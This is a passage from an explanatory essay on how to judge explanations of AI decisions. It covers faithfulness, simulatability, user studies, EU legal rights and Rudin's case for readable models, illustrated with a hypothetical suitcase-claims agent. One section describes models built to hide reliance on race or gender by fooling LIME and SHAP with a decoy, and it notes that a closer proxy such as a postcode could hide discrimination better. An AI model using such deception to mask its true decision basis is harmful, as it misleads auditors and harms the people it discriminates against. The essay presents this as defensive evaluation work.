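where D is the discrepancy between the explanation and the model, |e| is the size of the explanation, and λ sets the price of each extra detail. If λ is 0, the full list of the network's weights wins. Faithfulness itself gives no value for λ, so the choice has to come from what the reader needs. An explanation can also be short, faithful and useless. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a counterfactual that correctly describes the model's behaviour but would require someone to change their age or race.

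Simulatability is a standard that judges an explanation by how well it helps people predict what a model will do, so it can be applied without knowing what happens inside the network. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, cite several user studies in support of the view that explanations must above all meet this standard. People's predictions are easy to test, and the tests expose explanations that sound fine but don't help anyone predict the model's behavior.

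However, people can predict an agent's decisions correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose customers who photograph their suitcases in the evening often catch the shadow of a strap, which the network mistakes for wear. "The agent refuses claims with evening photos" might then predict its decisions well, even though the network has no information about the time of day. The predictions would get worse in June, when the evenings are light.

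Doshi-Velez and Kim, who are associated with a more practical standard, divided evaluations into three kinds in 2017: experts doing a real task with the explanation, laypeople doing a simplified task, and automatic measures without people. Testing the real task measures the benefit that the explanation is supposed to bring, but the result depends on whose task it is. If a company judges explanations by how few complaints they produce, the most useful one may be a polite falsehood that discourages customers from appealing.

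Miller argued in 2019, after reviewing social science research, that AI explanations should resemble those in human conversation. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect a few selected causes instead of all of them. The contrast makes those causes much easier to select. A customer who asks why the agent refused the claim rather than paying it needs to hear that the agent noted wear instead of transit damage, but not about steps it would have taken either way, such as looking up the claims policy.

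The danger is that people may prefer explanations that show the causes they already expect. In Stefanowski (2026), *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, 148 people compared explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photos. For each photo, they saw up to six highlighted versions and could choose up to two. The ProtoPNet method received 1,045 points, and its two competitors received 763 and 643. People often chose versions that highlighted the features they considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. If a network had recognised tigers by the grass behind them, an explanation that accurately highlighted the grass would probably have scored lower than one that highlighted the stripes.

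### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose the suitcase network has mistaken a strap's shadow for a worn seam, and the agent refuses the claim with probability 0.9. The company considers two explanations. The short reason reads: "The photo shows wear along the seam, and we do not pay for wear. If it had shown transit damage, we would have paid €200." The feature list gives a weight for each of the photo's 40 patches, and the two patches that contain the shadow have the highest weights.

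The company tests both explanations, with the following invented results:

| Standard | Test | Short reason | Feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Fall in the probability of refusal after editing out what the explanation blames | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Simulatability | Decisions that customers predict correctly, out of 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Usefulness | Wrongly refused customers who send evidence that reverses the decision, out of 20 | 14 | 3 |
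| Fit with how people explain | Causes given | One, with a contrast | 40, without a contrast |

To test faithfulness, an editor smooths the seam in the photo but leaves the shadow. This hardly affects the decision, whereas removing the two patches with the highest weights nearly always changes it. The feature list is therefore far more faithful, but the short reason does better on the other three tests. Few customers would know what to do with 40 weights, but the short reason helps them even though it is wrong about the photo. They can look at the seam, see that it isn't worn and send a clearer picture.

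An engineer, by contrast, might find the weights more useful than the short reason. With the weights laid over the photo, she would see immediately that the network is reacting to a shadow. Given only the short reason, she might check the claims policy instead.

A third explanation would be better than either: "Our system took the dark band along the seam for wear." It is short, the customer can contest it, and it is much closer to what the network did. But the company can't write it until someone has read the weights, recognised the shadow and confirmed its effect with an edit. This work reduces the conflict between the standards, but doing it for every €200 claim would be expensive.

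### What researchers and practitioners measure

To find out how much attention researchers pay to these questions, Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from six recent meetings of three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
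| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new measure of explanation quality | 17% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |
| Formally defines explainability or interpretability | 11% |

The researchers conclude that the field has developed methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. The large differences in the table support this, but the small percentages are uncertain. Gemini agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so it got about one in eight wrong. If it wrongly answered yes at a similar rate, many of the papers in the 11% could be misclassified. The counts also reflect what papers claim, and a paper that claims to have tested faithfulness could have used any of several tests that can give conflicting results. The analysis left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

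They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen (44.1%) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it, and only four had run a user study. When choosing a method, 52.9% considered how easy to implement or well documented it was, 47.1% its popularity, and 29.4% whether rigorous research supported it.

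Even so, about three quarters of respondents found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. More than half of respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, and by that standard a plausible but false explanation could succeed.

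The researchers propose testing the field's automatic measures against real tasks. The suitcase company might check whether customers appeal more successfully when explanations score higher on faithfulness. If so, the score can replace some of the slower studies with people. Otherwise, the score may still accurately measure how faithful the explanations are to the network, but the company shouldn't use it to decide which letters to send.

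One objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that its developers could at least see their models' predictions becoming more accurate, whereas research on explanations has no comparable signal of progress. They exempt research on a model's internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. Their reply seems right for explanations meant to help people, although an explanation that predicts a previously unknown failure, as in OpenAI's work on sparse models, does provide some signal.

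### When methods contradict each other

Without an agreed standard, it is hard to know what to do when two methods explain the same decision differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. A simple measure is feature agreement, the share of the n most important features that two explanations have in common. Suppose one method ranks the seam first, the price second and the brand third, while another ranks the price first, the customer's wording second and the seam third. They share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure that also compares positions gives 0, because no feature has the same rank in both.

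Rawal and colleagues applied four explanation methods to a network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP gave the patient's blood glucose the most weight and treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes, whereas Integrated Gradients treated body mass index as evidence for it.

In both cases, the network and the patient were the same. Nobody has a correct explanation of a neural network against which to judge the explanations. Researchers can instead change the features rated important and see whether the output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that SHAP and LIME derive their scores in much the same way, so the test may favour methods that share its assumptions. Like SHAP and LIME, the test also relies on artificial inputs.

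Their own test, AXE, uses only real cases. For the suitcase agent, an explanation might list the price and the seam as the two most important features. AXE would find the past claims most similar to this one on those two features alone and check whether the agent made the same decision on them. If it did, those features predict the agent's behaviour. For the diabetes prediction, using four features and five similar cases, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

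The researchers also tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. These models based their decisions entirely on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that the explanation method would attribute their decisions to a harmless decoy. In all ten tests, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named a decoy. Of two measures based on changing the input, one failed in three tests and the other in seven.

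AXE is a test of simulatability with a simple algorithm in place of a person, and it has the same weakness. In Pong, for example, an explanation that named the ball would score nearly as well as one that named the opponent's paddle, whichever the agent was following. The decoys in the deception tests were poor substitutes for the protected attribute, since explanations that named them scored at most 0.77, while correct ones scored at least 0.95. A company hiding discrimination could choose a decoy that tracks the attribute more closely, such as a postcode. AXE also needs a table of separate features, which a photo or a long trace doesn't provide.

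Agreement between explanation methods is some evidence that they are right, especially if they work in different ways. But Schuster and Boge argue that agreement isn't enough, because all the methods could give the same wrong answer. They first want evidence that each method gives consistent results in related cases.

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted their automatic measures of explanation quality into 41 groups under seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The catalogue helps a company find a suitable measure, but the criteria can conflict, and the company must still decide which matters more. For example, the short reason for the suitcase refusal would do well on parsimony and plausibility, while the feature list would do well on fidelity.

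### What people do with explanations

User studies can show whether an explanation that people like also helps them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, using a chess assistant that recommended moves in practice puzzles. One group of players received no explanations. A second received placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which sound like reasons but contain no new information. A third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All the players then solved test puzzles without help.

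| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The score rewards speed and few moves. A score of 0.129 corresponds to solving a two-move puzzle without mistakes in about 30 seconds, and 0.102 to doing so in about 48. The difference in test scores between useful and placebic explanations was statistically significant, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought the assistant explained its moves. Ratings alone would have given the researchers no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

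Only about 30 players per group answered the questions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in how much people liked the two kinds of explanation. Players who received no explanations were just as satisfied, although the researchers had predicted that any coherent explanation would please people more than none. Players who received useful explanations also didn't score significantly higher on the test than those who received none. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles, mostly because they were unfinished or careless, and the result could depend on this choice. Because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, the study tests whether explanations can teach chess more than it tests whether an algorithm can explain an agent.

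In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the explanations' perceived usefulness differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it. A company therefore can't assume that the explanations people find most useful for understanding its agent will also seem most useful for predicting what it does next. An automatic evaluation also revealed problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. People may find causal explanations especially helpful, but they make a stronger claim about the agent than descriptions do.

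Explanations might even make decisions worse. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news report, describes a study of 228 experienced evaluators who reviewed proposals for innovations. AI systems that gave reasons may have led them to worse decisions than systems that only made recommendations. The proposed reason is that the explanations made bad recommendations more convincing. At the suitcase company, a supervisor who would have questioned a refusal given without a reason might approve one that mentioned the seam. The effect would be hard to detect by asking supervisors, since they would probably call the explanation helpful.

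### What the law asks for

People in the European Union sometimes have a legal right to an explanation, whatever researchers conclude. The EU's Court of Justice clarified one such right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

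According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The ruling itself, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also requires the explanation to be transparent and easily accessible.

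The Court therefore draws on several of the standards at once. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, and describing how different data would have led to a different result is a counterfactual explanation. The demand for a concise, intelligible account resembles Miller's standard, and the account's practical purpose is to let the customer understand and challenge the decision. Neither explanation of the suitcase refusal would clearly pass, because the feature list is hard to understand and the short reason cites wear that isn't there. A description of the dark band and of what the agent would have decided without it would come closest to passing.

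A company can't refuse to answer simply because the answer would reveal a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. But if the suitcase company rents its model, it can describe only the steps in its trace. The press release gives no test for how deep an account of the procedure "actually applied" has to go.

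Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, Agent Liability EU's online guide for companies, explains that the right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask the company using a high-risk AI system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The company that built the system has to supply the necessary information but doesn't have to answer the person directly. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, but not safety components in areas such as road traffic and water supply.

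It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, a week after the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amending law postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that other start dates stay the same unless the amendments specifically change them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading it has applied since August 2, 2026.

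But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A customer could reply that Annex III already lists them. Until a regulator or court settles this, it would be unsafe to assume either that the right is fully usable or that it has been postponed.

A suitcase claim would probably fall outside Annex III anyway, since the list covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The data-protection right isn't limited to these areas, and the small sum in the Austrian case suggests that a €200 claim wouldn't necessarily be too minor. The customer would still have to show that the decision was automated and affected them significantly. If an employee properly reviewed each refusal, the company could argue that the decision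 wasn't automated.

### One trace for an engineer, a customer and a court

One response to this disagreement is to stop looking for a single standard. Schuster and Boge defend a "strongly pluralist stance", based on how philosophers of science think about explanation. Someone who asks why there is a rainbow might want the laws of optics or the path of the light through the raindrops, and both answers can be good. Similarly, an engineer looking for a fault in a model needs a more faithful explanation, while a person deciding whether to trust one prediction usually needs a simpler one.

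Some researchers have written standards for particular purposes. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria for explanations in medical devices: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The researchers tested the first three on heat maps for a system that detects breast lesions, using 150 artificial mammograms. The maps changed noticeably when they altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the system's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist who saw such changes might wrongly conclude that the system was now relying on something else.

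Specifying the purpose doesn't remove every conflict. In this framework, a heat map is plausible if it matches the true position of the lesion, even if the system relied on an unrelated mark elsewhere in the image. A hospital that adds the four scores together could therefore prefer a map that hides this fault over one that reveals it. A low plausibility score is more useful as a warning to investigate the system than as a criticism of the map.

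Stefanowski describes a similar conflict between counterfactuals. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may be one that the person can't make, and a change they can make may be much larger. His team generates many counterfactuals and discards any that another one matches or beats on every criterion. If too many remain, the method picks the one closest to an imaginary counterfactual with the best score on every criterion. This avoids asking people for their preferences, but the way it measures closeness still determines how much each criterion counts.

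Pluralism is harder to apply when several people rely on the same record. The suitcase company's engineer needs the original photo, the exact model version and enough detail to rerun each step. The customer needs the reason for the refusal and a way to contest it. A court needs evidence that the company has described the procedure it actually used and hasn't altered the record. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) suggest using the Minimal Explanation Packet as a standard record for audits. A shared record would at least let the court compare what the company told the customer with what its engineer knew. But the company can't recover details it never stored or rerun a model its supplier has withdrawn.

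The three accounts also have to be compatible. The customer's letter may leave out most of what the engineer knows, but it shouldn't contradict her findings. If she has found that the network reacts to shadows, a letter that still gives a worn seam as the reason is false, rather than a simpler version of her account. Pluralists can accept this limit, because differences in purpose only justify differences in which facts an explanation includes.

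The limit does not help when nobody has examined the network. The trace contains "looks like wear", so the letter is consistent with everything the company has on file. The customer still receives the wrong reason, and the court has to decide whether the company should have looked further before sending the letter.

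## Building readable agents or explaining opaque ones

The suitcase company would have much less to investigate if it had built an agent that people could read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes wherever a decision has serious consequences. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She was writing about models that make one prediction at a time, such as a credit score, and some parts of her argument apply to agents better than others.

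### The case against explaining a black box

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what a black box does. If the imitation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. An explanation that is used because the black box is still needed must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and nobody knows which inputs those are.

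An imitation can also reproduce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. US courts use a secret formula called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

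This reasoning works best against surrogates. A counterfactual such as "The agent would have paid if the case had cost €250" can be exactly true without imitating the agent on any other claim. Rudin instead objects to such counterfactuals because the smallest change may not be the easiest one for the customer to make. She objects to heat maps because they leave out too much. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photo of a dog.

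Rudin's next premise is that a readable model is often just as accurate as a black box. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for data in which every column has a meaning, such as age or number of past strokes. If she is right, a company that explains a black box instead of using a readable model often risks a wrong explanation without gaining any accuracy.

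Finally, Rudin argues that people shouldn't have to bear this risk when a decision could take away their freedom or harm their health. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a few errors matter little. Rudin suggests a legal rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task.

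### Why an accurate model may have a readable twin

Rudin's reason for expecting accurate readable models in many fields is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. It contains every model that is almost as good as the best one:

R = { f ∈ F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, f* is the best of them, and ε is the extra loss the company will tolerate. If the best model misjudges 4% of past claims and ε is one percentage point, every model that misjudges at most 5% belongs to the set.

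In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) show why a large set of similarly accurate models probably includes a simple one. Their argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple neighbour that behaves nearly the same, as a decision tree can approximate a smooth curve with small steps. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly, so that similar models have similar losses. If the set is large enough to contain a complicated model and everything close to it, it also contains that model's simple neighbour.

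They illustrate the role of size with a class of 100,000 models and a smaller class drawn from it at random. If a share r of the large class is in the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of m randomly drawn models is also in it is approximately

1 − (1 − r)^m

When r is 1%, 526 models are enough for Semenova and colleagues' guarantee to hold with 99% probability. When r is 0.1%, it takes 5,156. Real simple models aren't a random sample of complicated ones, and the researchers call their example artificial.

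The set's size is hard to measure directly, but they offer a simpler way to judge it roughly. The company can train several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and the harder search for a readable model in it is worth the time.

A drawback of having many good models is that two of them can be equally accurate overall but give different results for a particular suitcase. With a readable rule, the customer could see exactly why the company refused her claim, but not why it chose this rule over an equally accurate one under which it would have paid her. Rudin sees the choice between models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

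### What changes with photos and long runs

The risk of a wrong explanation grows with the length of a run. If a surrogate is right about each step 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all four steps of a suitcase run 66% of the time, and all steps of a ten-step run 35% of the time.

The case for an equally good readable model is weaker for multi-step agents. The proofs by Semenova and colleagues assume that the data points are independent draws from a fixed source. An agent's steps meet neither condition, because each action affects what the agent observes next, and a different policy leads to different situations. A small ε can also add up over many steps. Suppose a readable policy makes one more mistake per hundred steps than a network, and any such mistake ruins the run. It will avoid these extra mistakes 96% of the time over four steps, but only 37% of the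 time over a hundred.

Photos cause a different problem. In the proofs, a "simple" model is one from a smaller class, but a small formula over pixels can be meaningless to a reader. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that neural networks currently have an advantage on images, sound and text, and that a model using only a few pixels wouldn't be interpretable. The simple tools that do well on tables also do much worse on photos, so their performance gives the company little reason to expect a large Rashomon set there.

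For images, Rudin proposes a network with a layer of prototypes at the end. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares parts of the photo with stored examples of the bird's head, throat and feathers, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. The sum is the actual basis of the decision, but the layers that compute how similar two patches are remain opaque. For the suitcase, the network might match a strap's shadow with a stored picture of a worn seam. An employee who saw the two patches side by side would probably notice the mistake, but couldn't tell why the network rated them as similar.

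Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions and ones people can check afterwards. They do want it for self-driving cars, because a failure of the car's vision could otherwise cause a crash that nobody can explain. But a self-driving car is also an agent that has to interpret images and make a long series of decisions, so the need is greatest where readable designs are hardest to build. One option is to apply the standard to individual steps instead of whole agents, since a claims agent that misreads a photo does no harm until it refuses or pays the claim.

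### Replies to Rudin

Poupart and colleagues consider readable designs too rigid for large agents. They also argue that methods like VIPER, which copy a network into a decision tree, struggle to capture a complex policy as a whole. They suggest that hybrid designs may be necessary.

Rudin has since accepted part of this point. In 2018 she wrote that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She and Semenova then wrote a 2026 paper with Moshkovitz and seven others. They still prefer readable models where feasible, but they state that many modern models, including large language models, "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

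The two statements are compatible because one is about a type of model and the other is about decisions. Even if nobody knows how to make a large language model fully readable, a claims decision may not need a large language model. The lack of an alternative also doesn't make post-hoc methods reliable. The same paper cites research in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour, which weakens Poupart and colleagues' hope of correcting agents by editing their networks.

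*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects more generally that readable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin could agree and still ask for evidence that the opaque model gives better results. Where it does, the patient has to weigh a better chance of recovery against a worse explanation, and Rudin's argument includes no rule for that choice.

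Readable models can also mislead. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) shows that the path through a decision tree can include tests that made no difference to the decision. The company might write its payment rule as a tree that first tests whether the price is above €200 and then checks the cause of the damage. The path for the refused suitcase would be "price above €200, cause wear". A customer could easily conclude that the company would have paid for a cheaper suitcase, although it refuses every claim for wear.

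They propose to report only a smallest sufficient set of features. Let κ be the model, v the actual input and c the decision. A set X of features is sufficient if

for every input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped. For the refused suitcase, X contains only the cause. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that explanations read directly off trees and rule lists often contain a lot of unnecessary information. But they also found that a computer can usually work out the minimal set quickly for such models, so they still see good reasons to use them. Their criticism is directed at the idea that a readable model needs no further explanation.

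The last reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it is partly wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that summaries of a model's behaviour are often made less accurate so that they are easier to use, and that whether this is acceptable depends on the task. They add that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need a faithful explanation. Similarly, an engineer can follow up a misleading heat map with an experiment and lose little time. This defence doesn't apply to a customer who is given the explanation as the final reason for a refusal and can't test it.

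### Does readability cost performance?

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules made about as many errors of each type as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Because the COMPAS questionnaire is so long, if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

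This comparison is less relevant to neural networks than it seems. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning method, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from a 2018 credit-scoring contest in which researchers had to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did, and one by Rudin and her colleagues won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data made far more difference.

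Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's group, which has a position to defend. She points out that the field has an opposite bias, because journals and conferences often reject papers that find little difference between methods. Rudin and colleagues accept that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, and deny only that making a model readable does so in general. The distinction matters less for an agent whose tree needs thousands of nodes, because making the tree smaller may be the only way to make it readable.

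Other researchers still disagree about whether readable models must perform worse than opaque ones. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* calls the superiority of black boxes a myth. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, describe the trade-off as fundamental. Yet they cite a study by Braakman and colleagues that predicted whether students would pass a course. In that study, a more readable method of choosing the relevant student records did as well as a less readable one. Only the choice of records was readable, and it relied on attention weights, which may not reflect the model's reasoning.

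In control tasks, decision trees and programs match neural networks on simple games but often fall behind on harder tasks, such as controlling simulated robots. In many of these comparisons, the readable agent receives exact object positions, and its score can fall sharply when it has to find the objects itself. Many readable policies are also copies of a network, so their developers had to train the opaque agent anyway.

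The available comparisons of agents built on language models don't show what the suitcase company would gain or lose by choosing a readable agent. The developers of Steerling-8B compared it with models that had used more computing power, on benchmarks instead of long runs with tools. *AutoHarness* compared written programs with a language model that chose every move, but only in text games with clear rules. A fair test would give two agents, one readable and one opaque, the same photos, tools and budget, and count correct outcomes over whole runs. It would also give both development teams the same time to find and repair faults, since Rudin expects readable models to gain most from repair.

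### A suitcase agent with one opaque part

The company doesn't need a language model to plan each step, because the steps are always the same. In this design, a neural network looks at the photo and reports either wear or transit damage. Under a written rule, the system refuses claims for wear and otherwise pays the price the customer entered in a form, up to €200. A separate program logs every tool call with its result, so the agent can't alter the record. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that developers should build transparency into agents from the start, and they list verifiable logging among the features agents in critical settings will need.

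The company tests the photo reader on 1,000 suitcases that an expert has inspected by hand, with these invented results:

| True cause | Suitcases | Read as wear | Read as transit damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | 400 | 388 | 12 |
| Transit damage | 600 | 30 | 570 |

The reader is wrong about 42 suitcases, an error rate of 4.2%. A refused customer, however, wants to know how many refusals are wrong. In the test, it is 30 out of 418, or 7%. The figure also depends on who makes claims. If 7,000 of next year's 10,000 claims are for real transit damage, the reader will misread about 5% of them, or 350, as wear. It will correctly report wear in about 97% of the other 3,000, or 2,910. Then

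350 / (350 + 2,910) ≈ 0.107

so nearly 11% of refusals will be wrong. Even the 5% is uncertain, because a test with 600 suitcases is compatible with anything from about 3% to 7%.

The rule makes some of the consequences easier to limit because no payment can exceed €200. If the estimate that about 90 customers will wrongly receive money is right, those mistakes will cost at most about €18,000 in total.

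| Question | Part that answers it | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent ever pay more than €200? | Rule | Certain, if only the rule can trigger payments |
| Would it have paid if the reader had reported transit damage? | Rule | Certain |
| What did the reader report, and which version of the rule applied? | Log | Certain, if the log is complete and unaltered |
| Was this suitcase really worn? | Photo reader | Estimated from its errors on other suitcases |
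| Did the strap's shadow cause the reading? | Tests on edited photos | Exact for each photo tested, estimated for other photos |
| How many refusals will be wrong next year? | Test results and past claims | Estimated, and only if photos and customers stay similar |

To reduce wrong refusals, the company can add the earlier rule that passes a claim to an employee when the photo reader's result contradicts the customer's account. Most customers who file a claim will report transit damage, so employees would have to check nearly all of the 3,260 suitcases that the agent would otherwise refuse. The agent would still settle about two thirds of claims alone. Employees should probably judge the photo before they see the photo reader's result, so that the result doesn't influence them.

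The agent can't deal with a broken wheel or an unusual request unless someone writes a rule for it. The design also suits claims better than open-ended work such as research or programming, where nobody can list the relevant quantities beforehand and readable rules can do little more than block forbidden actions.

How much the rule explains also depends on what the network outputs. If the company trained the photo reader to output "pay" or "refuse" instead of a cause, the rule would be a single line that anyone could read, but the whole decision would take place inside the network.
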